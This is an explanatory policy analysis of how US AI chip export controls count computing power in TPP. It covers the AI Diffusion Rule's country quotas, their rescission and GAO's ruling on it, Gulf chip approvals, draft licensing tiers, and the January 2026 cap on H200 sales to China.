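| In 790 million TPP | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 6,237 | 2,743 | 1,828 |
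| 8-bit speed (quintillion operations per second) | 98.7 | 98.7 | 65.8 |
| 4-bit speed (quintillion operations per second) | not supported | 197.5 | 197.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 239,500 | 175,600 | 117,000 |
| Maximum power of the servers (megawatts) | 64 | 39 | 28 |
| Rent per hour | $141,000 | $97,000 | $75,000 |

A country that fills its quota with B300s gets two-thirds of the 8-bit speed that H200s would give it, and less than half of the memory bandwidth. B300s are better only in 4-bit arithmetic, power and cost. The 4-bit advantage is also smaller than it looks, because an H200 can store weights as 4-bit numbers and calculate with them at 8 bits. That halves the data it has to read, which is most of the benefit in the second stage. A buyer with plenty of money and electricity but little quota left would often do better with H200s, which BIS is very unlikely to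 have intended.

Newer chips have the advantage of fast links across larger groups. A GB300 rack connects 72 chips with very fast links, while an H200 server connects eight. IFP's analysis of Nvidia's figures shows the H200's utilization falling by a factor of 3.5 when a job spreads from eight chips to 64 over slower links. That test involved a very large model that had to answer very quickly. Most jobs don't need such large groups of tightly linked chips, and IFP's experts reported little or no loss for smaller models.

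ChinaTalk extends the argument about links by comparing two imaginary countries, each with two million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few large data centers. The other has about seven million chips, most of them weak or old. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train frontier models. Splitting a job among many weak chips means more data has to travel between chips, which is slow. Even in a server with eight B200s, the chips can read a combined 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another.

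As the example shows, countries with equal sums can have very unequal capacity. The gap would have been narrower under the AI Diffusion Rule, because many of the second country's chips are of types like the H20, which fell below the control threshold and did not count. A quota filled with A100s, one of the weakest chips that did count, would still have provided substantial computing capacity.

A sum of TPP therefore overrates the B300 compared with the H200 for 8-bit training and most inference, but underrates the GB300 for the few jobs that need dozens of tightly linked chips, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

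### The dispute over shrinking limits

CSIS calculated how many newer chips the limits would allow. A country allocation equal to 50,000 H100s would cover 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s. Because chip performance has doubled about every 1.9 years, CSIS projected that the same allocation would cover about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The LPP exception, equal to 1,700 H100s, would cover 448 GB300s or about 217 of the 2027 chips. CSIS argued that limits that sound generous would become increasingly tight in practice.

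The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a trade group whose members include Nvidia and AMD, made the same complaint in its comments to BIS. It wrote that the country limits did not account for how fast the use of computing power was growing, and called the LPP limit "already outdated" three months after the rule's publication. The TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and those members expected each future product to double or triple it again.

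A defender of the quota could reply that a limit on computing power is supposed to allow fewer chips as each chip gets faster. By BIS's measure, 13,192 GB300s have the same computing power as 50,000 H100s, so a country that buys the GB300s has lost nothing. A hospital that needs a fixed amount of computation to read its scans, for example, needs fewer chips when each one is faster.

This reply holds only to the extent that TPP reflects the speed a buyer can use. The GB300 rates 3.8 times as high as the H100 but is only 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits, so a quota of GB300s has about two-thirds of the 8-bit speed of a quota of H100s. For a buyer that can't use 4-bit arithmetic, the limit does shrink, but by about a third rather than the 74 percent that the chip counts suggest. Some of the industry's fourfold growth in TPP probably also comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

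The critics are also right that needs grow. Ordinary users move to larger models and ask more of them, so computing power that was plenty for a country in 2025 may be tight in 2027. How much this matters depends on the quota. BIS wanted the country allocation to keep buyers behind the frontier, and a fixed limit keeps them further behind each year. The limits for NVEUs, by contrast, rose eightfold over the two years, faster than chip performance, so a company could have had 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025 and 84,400 GB300s in 2027.

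The complaint is strongest for the LPP exception, which BIS created to let ordinary orders through. One GB300 rack, Nvidia's standard rack, has 72 × 60,000 = 4.32 million TPP, so a buyer could get six a year under the exception. The seller would have to notify BIS before shipping even one, because the reporting threshold was 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

Countries that bought early would also have had a problem replacing their chips. Suppose Arvenia had filled its allocation with H100s in 2025 and wanted to replace them with Rubins of equal total TPP in 2027. BIS had said that lost, broken, relocated and resold chips would stop counting toward the allocation, but it had not mentioned chips that their owner retires, so Arvenia might have had to find a foreign buyer for its old servers first.

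The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that even replacing a failed part could use up quota, unless an existing exception for spare parts applied. It also warned that unfinished chips could be counted several times. In its example, wafers pass through several countries for manufacturing and packaging, and 0.9 million TPP of actual capacity adds 2.7 million to the countries' combined totals. BIS's exception for manufacturing would have prevented much of this repeated counting, since only licensed shipments counted toward quotas, but the association noted that the exception did not cover repair or maintenance.

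BIS expected to revise its numbers and planned to review the country allocations every year. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained why revisions would be necessary for the threshold that determines which chips are controlled. He said chips improve exponentially, so more of them will cross any fixed threshold over time, including some that nobody thinks of as AI chips today. The government would therefore have to keep reassessing the danger. Heim said the threshold should go up if AI turned out to be fairly harmless over the next three years, but there might be reasons to keep it if progress sped up.

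Raising quotas automatically as chips improve would have addressed the industry's complaint, but it would have relied on the assumption that the safe amount of computing power rises just as fast. It might not, because better training methods let developers do more with the same hardware. A yearly review avoids that assumption, but a buyer planning a data center can't know the result in advance, and the rule did not commit BIS to any increase.

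### Other units

BIS could have chosen a different unit. One way to compare the candidates is to express a quota of 49,900 H200s in each unit and work out how many B300s the same limit would allow. The figures for power, memory and money again come from IFP's server data.

| Unit of the limit | B300s allowed | What it counts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 49,900 | A weak chip counts as much as a strong one |
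| Electric power | 33,700 | An inefficient chip counts for more than an efficient one |
| Memory bandwidth | 29,900 | Speed of arithmetic counts for nothing |
| Money, at 2025 rents | 27,300 | A shortage makes the same chip count for more |
| 8-bit speed | 21,900 | Extra 4-bit speed counts for nothing |
| TPP | 14,600 | Extra 4-bit speed counts in full, even if nobody uses it |

TPP is the strictest unit for this chip. The choice of unit alone changes the limit by a factor of 3.4, which is more than the difference between a country's basic and doubled allocations.

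A chip count is the easiest unit to check, but also the easiest to exploit, because a country would wait for the best chips. With a limit of 49,900 chips of any kind, it could buy Rubins and have seven billion TPP, nearly nine times the actual quota. ChinaTalk is clearly right that operations per second are a more honest measure than the number of chips.

A limit in H100-equivalents needs a rule for converting other chips. If the rule is TPP, as with BIS's limits, the quota is the same but written in smaller numbers. Epoch AI converts by 8-bit speed, which makes a GB300 worth 2.5 H100s instead of 3.8. Without a stated rule, a third of a GB300 buyer's quota would be open to dispute.

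A quota based on memory bandwidth would count an H200 as more than an H100, which is right for inference. But bandwidth is a poor measure of the training capacity that worried BIS. An A100 has 60 percent of an H100's bandwidth but less than a third of its TPP. Bandwidth would also be unworkable as a measure for some designs. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with its memory on the same piece of silicon, and advertises a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. One of these chips would use as much quota as 6,000 H100s. Bandwidth is more useful as a second test for a single chip, which is how BIS used it in January 2026.

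Inspectors could check a power limit from outside, since a large data center can't hide its grid connection. But newer chips do more computing per watt. The 64 megawatts that run a quota of H200s would run enough B300s for 1.8 billion TPP, so a limit in megawatts would allow more performance with every generation unless BIS kept lowering it. If the limit included power for cooling, it would allow fewer chips in Malaysia than in Switzerland, where cooling takes less power.

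A limit in dollars would adjust to a chip's market value, including the value of its memory and links, but prices also reflect scarcity. The CNAS (2026) analysis of the chip shortage, from a Washington think tank, found that H100 rental prices had risen, although the cost of computing had been falling for years. Under a spending limit, a country could have bought less computing power because other customers wanted more. Sellers could also evade the limit with false invoices, and the TPUs that Google installs in its own data centers have no sale price.

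For the years the quotas were meant to cover, 8-bit speed is probably the closest measure of the performance developers could use. But chipmakers could easily have exploited a quota based on it by designing a chip with modest 8-bit speed and very fast 4-bit arithmetic, then selling it in large numbers because the quota would not have counted the 4-bit speed. BIS prevented this by always counting a chip's highest rating, though this overrates chips like the B300 until software can make full use of their fastest arithmetic.

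## The end of the country quotas and the chip counts that followed

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, and BIS promised to repeal it and write a replacement. The formal repeal came 18 months later. In between, the US government approved large chip sales to the Gulf one buyer at a time, and it usually stated the amounts as numbers of chips.

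### Why BIS dropped the rule

In its press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS gave no figures and did not criticize TPP as a unit.

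The complaint about innovation is hard to assess without figures. American developers could have bought unlimited chips at home, so any harm would have come mainly from lost sales abroad and the cost of vetting. Since most countries would probably have stayed below their limit, the lost sales would have been in a few fast-growing markets, such as Malaysia, India and the Gulf.

There is more evidence for the diplomatic complaint. Poland's government had called its ranking "incomprehensible". When the rule came out, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said chip sales to the European Union were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

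Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, saying it would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It now predicted new jobs and a smaller trade deficit. Nvidia sold most of the chips that the quotas covered, so it had the most to gain from their end. A week earlier, other large companies had told a Senate committee that it was important for the world to use American AI.

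That testimony reflected a fear that countries short of American chips would turn to China. They could not have bought much there in the short run, since even IFP's most generous estimate was that China would add only about a twentieth as much computing power from its own chips in 2026 as the United States would. The fear makes more sense for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may have more to export and customers may remember that the United States turned them away.

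The rule also had supporters, including Anthropic, which had asked BIS to tighten parts of it, mainly because of smuggling. The best argument for keeping the quotas was probably that the US government can raise a limit whenever it likes but can't easily take back a hundred thousand chips already running in another country. This argument supports having some limit for a while, but it doesn't show that Poland needed one.

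On the same day, BIS published three sets of guidance warning companies about Huawei's AI chips, about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and about smuggling. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025), companies had to check their customers more carefully, while countries that the rule would have limited could now work with American companies on AI. Sellers had to judge whether a buyer was honest, though they no longer had to check how much TPP remained in a country's quota.

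### A rule that existed only on paper

BIS has to publish a new regulation to repeal an existing one, and a press release isn't enough. Until it published one, the country allocations and the other limits stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS was vague about this at first. It wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version of the same press release it wrote that it had "initiated" one.

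The difference mattered to Congress because, under the Congressional Review Act, an agency has to send each new rule to both houses before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote it down. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the act.

The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the process of repeal, and that the press release merely informed the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to the Rescission* (May 12, 2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it found that the order to ignore the rule was final, because it applied to every company, had future effect, and freed companies from licensing and reporting duties that were still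 law. GAO concluded that BIS should therefore have sent the order to Congress.

The decision had little immediate effect. BIS kept its policy, and Congress could have overturned it only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Exporters faced a longer-term risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised them to keep checking their deals against the unenforced rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that shipped chips without a license in the summer of 2025 was relying on the promise of an administration that would leave office before the five years ended. Pillsbury thought such a company could arguably cite the press release in its defense. It also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods after a known violation, so anyone who later resold or serviced the chips could have been at risk too.

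When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also put an older control in doubt. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license for controlled chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule had moved this requirement from § 744.23 of the regulations to § 742.6, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, so companies asked whether it still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, describes the guidance as a direct response to confusion in the industry. If BIS had repealed the rule properly in 2025, it would have had to decide then where the older requirement belonged.

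### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinded the rule, which BIS wrote "has never been enforced". In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new regulation.

An investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, has the most detailed public list of deletions. Gayed was recommending Nvidia's shares, but his list goes through the regulations section by section and is consistent with the shorter account by Morrison Foerster, who also describe what BIS kept.

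| Part of the January 2025 rule | Status after November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Country allocations of 790 million TPP | Gone |
| NVEU and UVEU limits | Gone |
| License exception for buyers in the listed allies | Gone |
| LPP exception for small orders | Gone |
| License requirement for model weights | Gone |
| Worldwide license requirement for controlled chips | Replaced by a requirement for certain destinations |
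| License exception for chip manufacturing | Still in force |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, whatever their destination | Still in force |

The control on model weights had its own classification, 4E091. BIS deleted it along with the threshold of 10^26 training operations, the definition of model weights, a warning sign for cloud providers, and the provision that extended the control to weights produced abroad with American technology. BIS had designed the weights control and the chip quotas to work together, since a country that can't train a frontier model might otherwise obtain a finished one.

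BIS needed both of the surviving provisions for its new controls. Before 2025, BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made chips only for certain destinations and buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended that claim worldwide. Because BIS kept the extension, it can add a country to its license list without first extending its jurisdiction to chips going there. The manufacturing exception lets chips travel between factories for packaging and testing. Without it, a license requirement for a country like Malaysia, where many chips are packaged and tested, would disrupt the supply of chips to everyone else.

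The new license list keeps the countries that needed licenses before 2025 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS found an "unacceptable risk of diversion." All five had been subject to the 790 million TPP limit, and most buyers in them had needed no license in the 18 months since May 2025. Supporters of the quotas can fairly say that this was the danger BIS had described in January 2025. But the finding covers only five of the well over 100 countries that the old rule had limited, which supports the complaint that the rule was too broad.

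BIS did not set an allocation for any of the five countries. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, provided the seller files reports. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company had to pass vetting and could place at most 7 percent of its TPP in Malaysia. Under the 2026 rule, the same company can place any amount there, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license. SemiAnalysis had accused the Biden administration of favoring the big American cloud companies. The 2026 rule favors them more than the AI Diffusion Rule did in these five countries, though it restricts their competitors much less almost everywhere else.

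The new regulation does set one limit in aggregate TPP, a threshold of 12 million for computing power supplied to companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS is taking comments on the whole regulation until January 19, 2027, and may still change it.

### Chip counts for the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licenses for controlled chips since 2023, and they still needed them after the decision of May 2025. But the decision removed the total at which BIS would have begun to refuse licenses. The two governments and their companies then negotiated amounts directly with the US government.

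On the day BIS dropped the rule, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 GB300s to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as the first part of a much larger order. That week, the Emirates reached the preliminary understanding on 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Reuters reported that a fifth of these would go to the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

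The actual approvals were smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft disclosed that month that it had received licenses in September to ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s to the Emirates. It had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under earlier licenses.

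The table converts these amounts at 60,000 TPP for a GB300 and 4,992 for an A100.

| Arrangement | Amount | TPP | Share of 790 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the Emirates, September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 302 million | 38% |
| Humain, first order, May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s | 1.08 billion | 137% |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | 2.1 billion | 266% |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | 2.1 billion | 266% |
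| Emirates, preliminary, one year | 500,000 chips, if all are GB300s | 30 billion | 3,797% |

The country allocation is the right comparison for G42 and Humain only if they would have stayed unvetted. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, each could have applied to become an NVEU, with a limit in its home country of 1.58 billion TPP in late 2025 and 2.69 billion from April 2026. If the company had no other chips in the country, an approval for 2.1 billion would have modestly exceeded the first limit but fit within the second about five months later. It is unclear whether either company would have passed the vetting.

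If Microsoft had become a UVEU, its chips would not have counted toward the Emirates' allocation. Its 302 million TPP is about 19,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the earlier 21,500 A100-equivalents brings the total to just under 26,000 H100-equivalents, which would have fit under the 7 percent limit once the company owned about 370,000 H100-equivalents worldwide.

The preliminary figure for the Emirates is much larger. G42's fifth would be 300,000 chips over three years. If they were all GB300s, they would total 18 billion TPP, about 3.6 times what an NVEU could have owned there in 2027. The American companies' share would be 72 billion TPP, which even the rule's most generous category would have ruled out. To place that much in one country at 7 percent each, the companies would have needed about 65 million H100-equivalents worldwide between them. OpenAI used 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

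The size of the plan also depends on which chips arrive. Half a million H100s a year would be 7.9 billion TPP, while half a million Rubins would be 70 billion. If the Emirates bought B200s in 2025, GB300s in 2026 and Rubins in 2027, they would receive 118 billion TPP over the three years, more than half of it in the last year. When a plan sets only the number of chips, its total computing power grows as chips improve, which is why BIS had preferred TPP.

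Under the text still in the regulations, BIS was to refuse licenses that took the Emirates or Saudi Arabia past 790 million TPP. Each approval of November 2025 was for more than twice that amount, so either would have exceeded even a doubled limit. If the quotas were still law, as GAO later decided, BIS was approving sales that it was supposed to refuse under its own regulations.

### Equivalent in what respect?

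An approval for 35,000 GB300-equivalents is better defined than one for 35,000 chips. It lets the buyer choose other products, and it keeps the approved amount of computing power from growing when Nvidia releases a faster chip. Some conversion was unavoidable because the Emirates also buy from Cerebras, whose giant chips can't sensibly be counted as one GB300 each.

But the Commerce Department's short announcement did not include a conversion rule, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose Humain bought only H200s.

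| Basis for the conversion | H200s for 35,000 GB300s | TPP of those H200s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 132,600 | 2.10 billion |
| 8-bit speed | 88,400 | 1.40 billion |
| Memory bandwidth | 58,300 | 0.92 billion |

Humain gets more than twice as many H200s if its approval is converted by TPP rather than by memory bandwidth. Depending on the measure, the approval equals 1.2 to 2.7 country allocations.

Microsoft's figure, by contrast, counts new chips in units of an old one. Its 60,400 A100s equal about 5,000 GB300s by TPP, 7,500 by 16-bit speed, and 15,000 by memory bandwidth. The TPP count is lower than the 16-bit count because the A100 lacks the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that raise the GB300's rating. The licenses presumably name the products and quantities, so Microsoft and BIS would know what Microsoft was allowed to ship, but outsiders can only estimate the number of chips to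 within a factor of three.

TPP is the most likely basis because BIS already uses it to classify chips and has asked exporters for it on the application form since 2025. If TPP is the basis, the government could have made that clear by adding "2.1 billion TPP" to its announcement.

### The draft tiers of early 2026

The promised replacement nearly arrived in February 2026. BIS's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), announced a plan to "rescind portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and set up a more streamlined system. On February 26, the Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the press soon obtained the details. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for almost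 all AI chip exports worldwide, but that officials might change it substantially or shelve it.

According to Tom's Hardware, larger orders would face stricter conditions. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a quick review. For medium orders, the buyer would need the Commerce Department's clearance before applying for a license, and would have to disclose its business activities and perhaps accept inspections. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances.

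| Step in the draft | TPP | Share of 790 million | Nearest limit in the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 60 million | 8% | LPP exception: 26.9 million a year |
| 100,000 GB300s | 6 billion | 759% | NVEU limit in 2027: 5.06 billion |
| 200,000 GB300s | 12 billion | 1,519% | None for a single unvetted buyer or NVEU |

The middle row comes from a Reuters report summarized by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. It says foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances between governments, and inspections would begin near 200,000. Tom's Hardware gives roughly the same sizes but reverses the conditions, with inspections for medium orders and assurances for the largest, so the two accounts can't both be right about what each size required.

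The accounts may also differ on the unit. In TrendForce's summary, the steps are numbers of chips, while in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the lowest step covers fewer than 1,000 GB300s "or chips with equivalent computing capacity". A limit of 1,000 chips of any kind would allow 15.8 million TPP in H100s or 140 million in Rubins. If officials converted by computing capacity, they would again have needed to specify the method.

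None of these steps was a quota, so a country could have received any number of chips as long as each buyer met the conditions for its size. If the lowest step applied to each shipment, as the wording in Tom's Hardware suggests, fourteen quickly approved shipments would have exceeded an entire country allocation. Reuters reported that, as a safeguard, buyers seeking an exemption would have had to run software that stops the chips from being linked into large clusters, and chipmakers would have had to monitor the chips after export. The software requirement fits BIS's original worry better than a sum of ratings does, because it deals directly with linking. But buyers would have controlled the software and might have had a reason to remove it.

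The reports prompted comparisons with the Biden rule, and the Commerce Department rejected those comparisons the same day. It called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and said the department would not bring it back. Instead, it wanted to formalize the approach used in its Middle East agreements.

The denial was accurate about the most criticized parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, since the draft had no country totals and no list of favored allies. But like that rule, it had a worldwide license requirement, easier terms for small orders, and a role for assurances from foreign governments. It was also harsher on the 18 allies the 2025 rule had listed. A German company could have bought 10,000 GB300s under the 2025 rule after signing a certificate, but under the draft it would have needed clearance and then a license.

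The draft lasted about two weeks before the Commerce Department withdrew it on March 13. An official told Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft" (Freifeld, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) notes that the government's website did not give a reason. The regulation that BIS issued in November required licenses for far fewer countries.

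### A negotiated count against a published quota

A negotiated approval has an advantage over a country total for controlling clusters, because officials know who the buyer is and where the chips will go and can judge the danger of each site. The country allocation treated one large cluster and many small ones alike. A negotiated amount can also reflect a country's size and plans, which would have avoided the dispute over giving India and Malta the same limit.

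Negotiation also gives the United States something to bargain with. The law firm Jenner & Block anticipated this in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, which suggested that new export restrictions could serve as leverage in trade talks. The Emirates' licenses for Nvidia and Cerebras hardware required the country to match every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in AI infrastructure in the United States. Tom's Hardware reckons that the same term would double the price of hardware for other countries, but this overstates the cost, since the buyer owns what it invests in and may earn a return on it. The term still favors rich buyers, because a country that can barely afford one data center can't finance a second one in the United States.

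The investment's effect on security is also unclear. Paying for a building in the United States does not make the owner's chips in Abu Dhabi harder to smuggle or rent out. It does give the owner more to lose by breaking its promises, since the US government could freeze or seize the property. The strength of that deterrent depends on whether the government would risk an important partnership to punish a breach.

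The main loss is predictability. A company in Arvenia could read the 2025 rule and work out how many H100s it might get, and with a working dashboard it could have seen how many were left. A company that has to negotiate can't tell a bank whether its data center will have chips, or on what terms. The Polish government already found it hard to plan around the quota, and planning would have been even harder if each large purchase had depended on talks with Washington.

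Separate approvals also make it easier to lose track of the total. Each deal for 35,000 GB300-equivalents may be reasonable alone. Officials could keep a running total in private, but under a published quota they have to keep one, and outsiders can check it. Congress, foreign governments and competing buyers have no such check on a series of negotiated deals, especially if each one names a different chip.

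The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could combine the two methods by negotiating each large purchase and still publishing the amount in TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule already let countries negotiate a doubling of their limits. In January 2026, BIS chose a published formula for certain sales to China, with a cap that depends on how much of the same product American customers buy.

### Sums in bills and treaty proposals

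Members of Congress have mostly used TPP as BIS did before 2025, to rate individual chips. The GAIN AI Act, which senators tried to attach to a defense bill in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to arms-embargoed countries. It defined those chips partly by their TPP but did not limit the combined TPP of the chips sold. Congress left it out of the final defense bill that December.

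*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a threshold based on the summed TPP of a cluster's chips. It was drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Countries would move every cluster with more total TPP than 16 H100s, or about 253,000, into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. One country allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule would have been enough for more than 3,000 clusters of that size.

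The proposal is far more drastic than anything BIS has considered, but it depends less on TPP being an accurate measure. A single rack of GB300s is 17 times over the threshold, so it wouldn't matter much if TPP overstated the rack's usable computing power by half. The threshold also applies only to chips that are linked or in the same place, so servers in unrelated hospitals across a country aren't counted together. Finding the clusters would be the hard part, since two ordinary eight-chip servers reach the limit and fit in a closet.

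## The January 2026 cap on sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, which had no quota under the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this in a regulation that took effect on January 15, 2026. The regulation moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition limits exports of each chip, measured in aggregate TPP, to half of what customers in the United States have received.

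### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The fastest version of the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, narrowly qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* joins the two tests with "or", but the regulation requires a chip to pass both. The bandwidth test excludes chips that have a modest TPP but very fast memory, which would be strong at inference.

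The easier review covers only exports from the United States. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips exported from other countries. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, so to qualify, the company must first bring them to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples. A presidential proclamation of January 14 put a 25 percent duty on chips imported this way. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) found that only the H200 and the MI325X met the criteria of both the regulation and the duty, and assumed that BIS would approve no other chips.

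### The wording of the limit

A license applicant must provide evidence that the total TPP going to China and Macau will be "no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped" to US customers for domestic use. The comparison covers "the same advanced computing commodities", from their first commercial shipment in the United States until the date of the application.

The binding text therefore measures the share in TPP, whereas BIS described it in the preamble as "no more than 50% of the total product shipped". The two measures agree if every chip of a product has the same TPP, because half the TPP is then half the chips. In that case, errors in the TPP rating cancel out, as they partly did in the company shares.

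Whether the limit is set in TPP or in units matters only when a product comes in versions with different TPP, as both the H200 and the H100 do. The H100, which also passes both tests, has a TPP of about 15,800 in its fastest version and 12,100 as a plug-in card. If Nvidia had shipped a million of the fastest version in the United States and wanted to export only cards, a limit in TPP would allow about 650,000 cards, while a limit in units would allow 500,000. But BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, power consumption and speed of data exchange with other chips, so the two versions are probably separate products with separate limits. BIS also asks applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, which suggests that it expected some variation within a product.

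The limit applies to each product across all sellers, so a server maker that wants to export H200s would have to count the H200s that Nvidia and everyone else had exported. BIS set no separate limit for individual Chinese buyers.

The applicant certifies all this and reports how many units have shipped in the United States. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the facts by any method it chose. The laboratory checks the chip's TPP and memory but not the sales figures. An applicant can also get case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before export. Without either, BIS goes back to presuming denial. CNAS points out that the administration could still approve exports above the threshold.

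### An example with two chips

Suppose an invented American chipmaker, Calder, sells two chips that pass both tests. The C1 has been on sale for two years, and the C2 is newer.

| | C1, March | C1, September | C2, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped for use in the United States | 600,000 | 640,000 | 50,000 |
| TPP per chip | 16,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Aggregate US TPP | 9.6 billion | 10.24 billion | 1 billion |
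| Limit for China and Macau | 4.8 billion | 5.12 billion | 500 million |
| The same limit in chips | 300,000 | 320,000 | 25,000 |
| Already exported there | 180,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Chips still available for export | 120,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Calder also sold 100,000 C1s to American cloud companies for data centers in Ireland, but these don't count because they are not for use in the United States. For every two C1s that Calder sells for domestic use, it can send one more to China. The limit stops growing when American customers move on to better chips, but it never shrinks. C1s that an American owner scraps or sells abroad stay in the total, because BIS counts shipments, not chips in use.

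Suppose that in March two server makers each apply to export 100,000 C1s. Each order fits within the 120,000 available, but together they exceed it by 80,000. The regulation counts chips "exported", so BIS would have to keep its own tally of unused licenses. The country allocation had the reverse problem, since it counted licensed chips that might never arrive.

### A share of US sales and a fixed amount

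The country allocation of 790 million TPP limited what a country could obtain regardless of what Americans bought. BIS wrote the conditions for China partly to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The 50 percent cap serves that aim only product by product. It does not count the chips China makes itself or the newer chips that only American buyers can get. The US lead depends much more on the 21,000 TPP ceiling, which keeps those newer chips out of China.

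Under the country allocation, a buyer that switched to better chips could have fewer of them. A cap set as a share of US sales doesn't force that tradeoff, because each new product comes with its own limit, and Americans tend to buy more computing power in every generation. For now, the performance ceiling keeps the cap from growing this way by excluding more powerful chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if BIS raised the ceiling, the same formula could allow 2.5 million GB300s. That is 150 billion TPP, more than nine times as much as a million H200s.

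BIS wrote in the preamble that eligible chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but it left this condition out of the regulation. A chipmaker might therefore try to qualify with a new chip designed to fit just under the two thresholds. It would first need to sell the chip to American customers, because the cap limits sales to China to half of the chip's US sales.

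BIS could have calculated a country's total under the quotas from its own license records, but for the China cap it depends on sales figures from companies that want to sell more. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress (IFP), 2026) notes that neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes figures in enough detail. Nvidia also may not always know where its chips end up, because server makers resell many of them.

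### How much the cap would allow

IFP and CNAS both started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and both assumed roughly half of these were H200s. IFP assumed 75 percent of them were in the United States, and CNAS 85 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations treated about two million H200s as US sales, but IFP and CNAS give roughly that number for the whole world, so the Council's estimate is probably too high.

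| Estimate | Amount | TPP | Country allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, H200 and MI325X | 817,000 chips | 13.1 billion | 17 |
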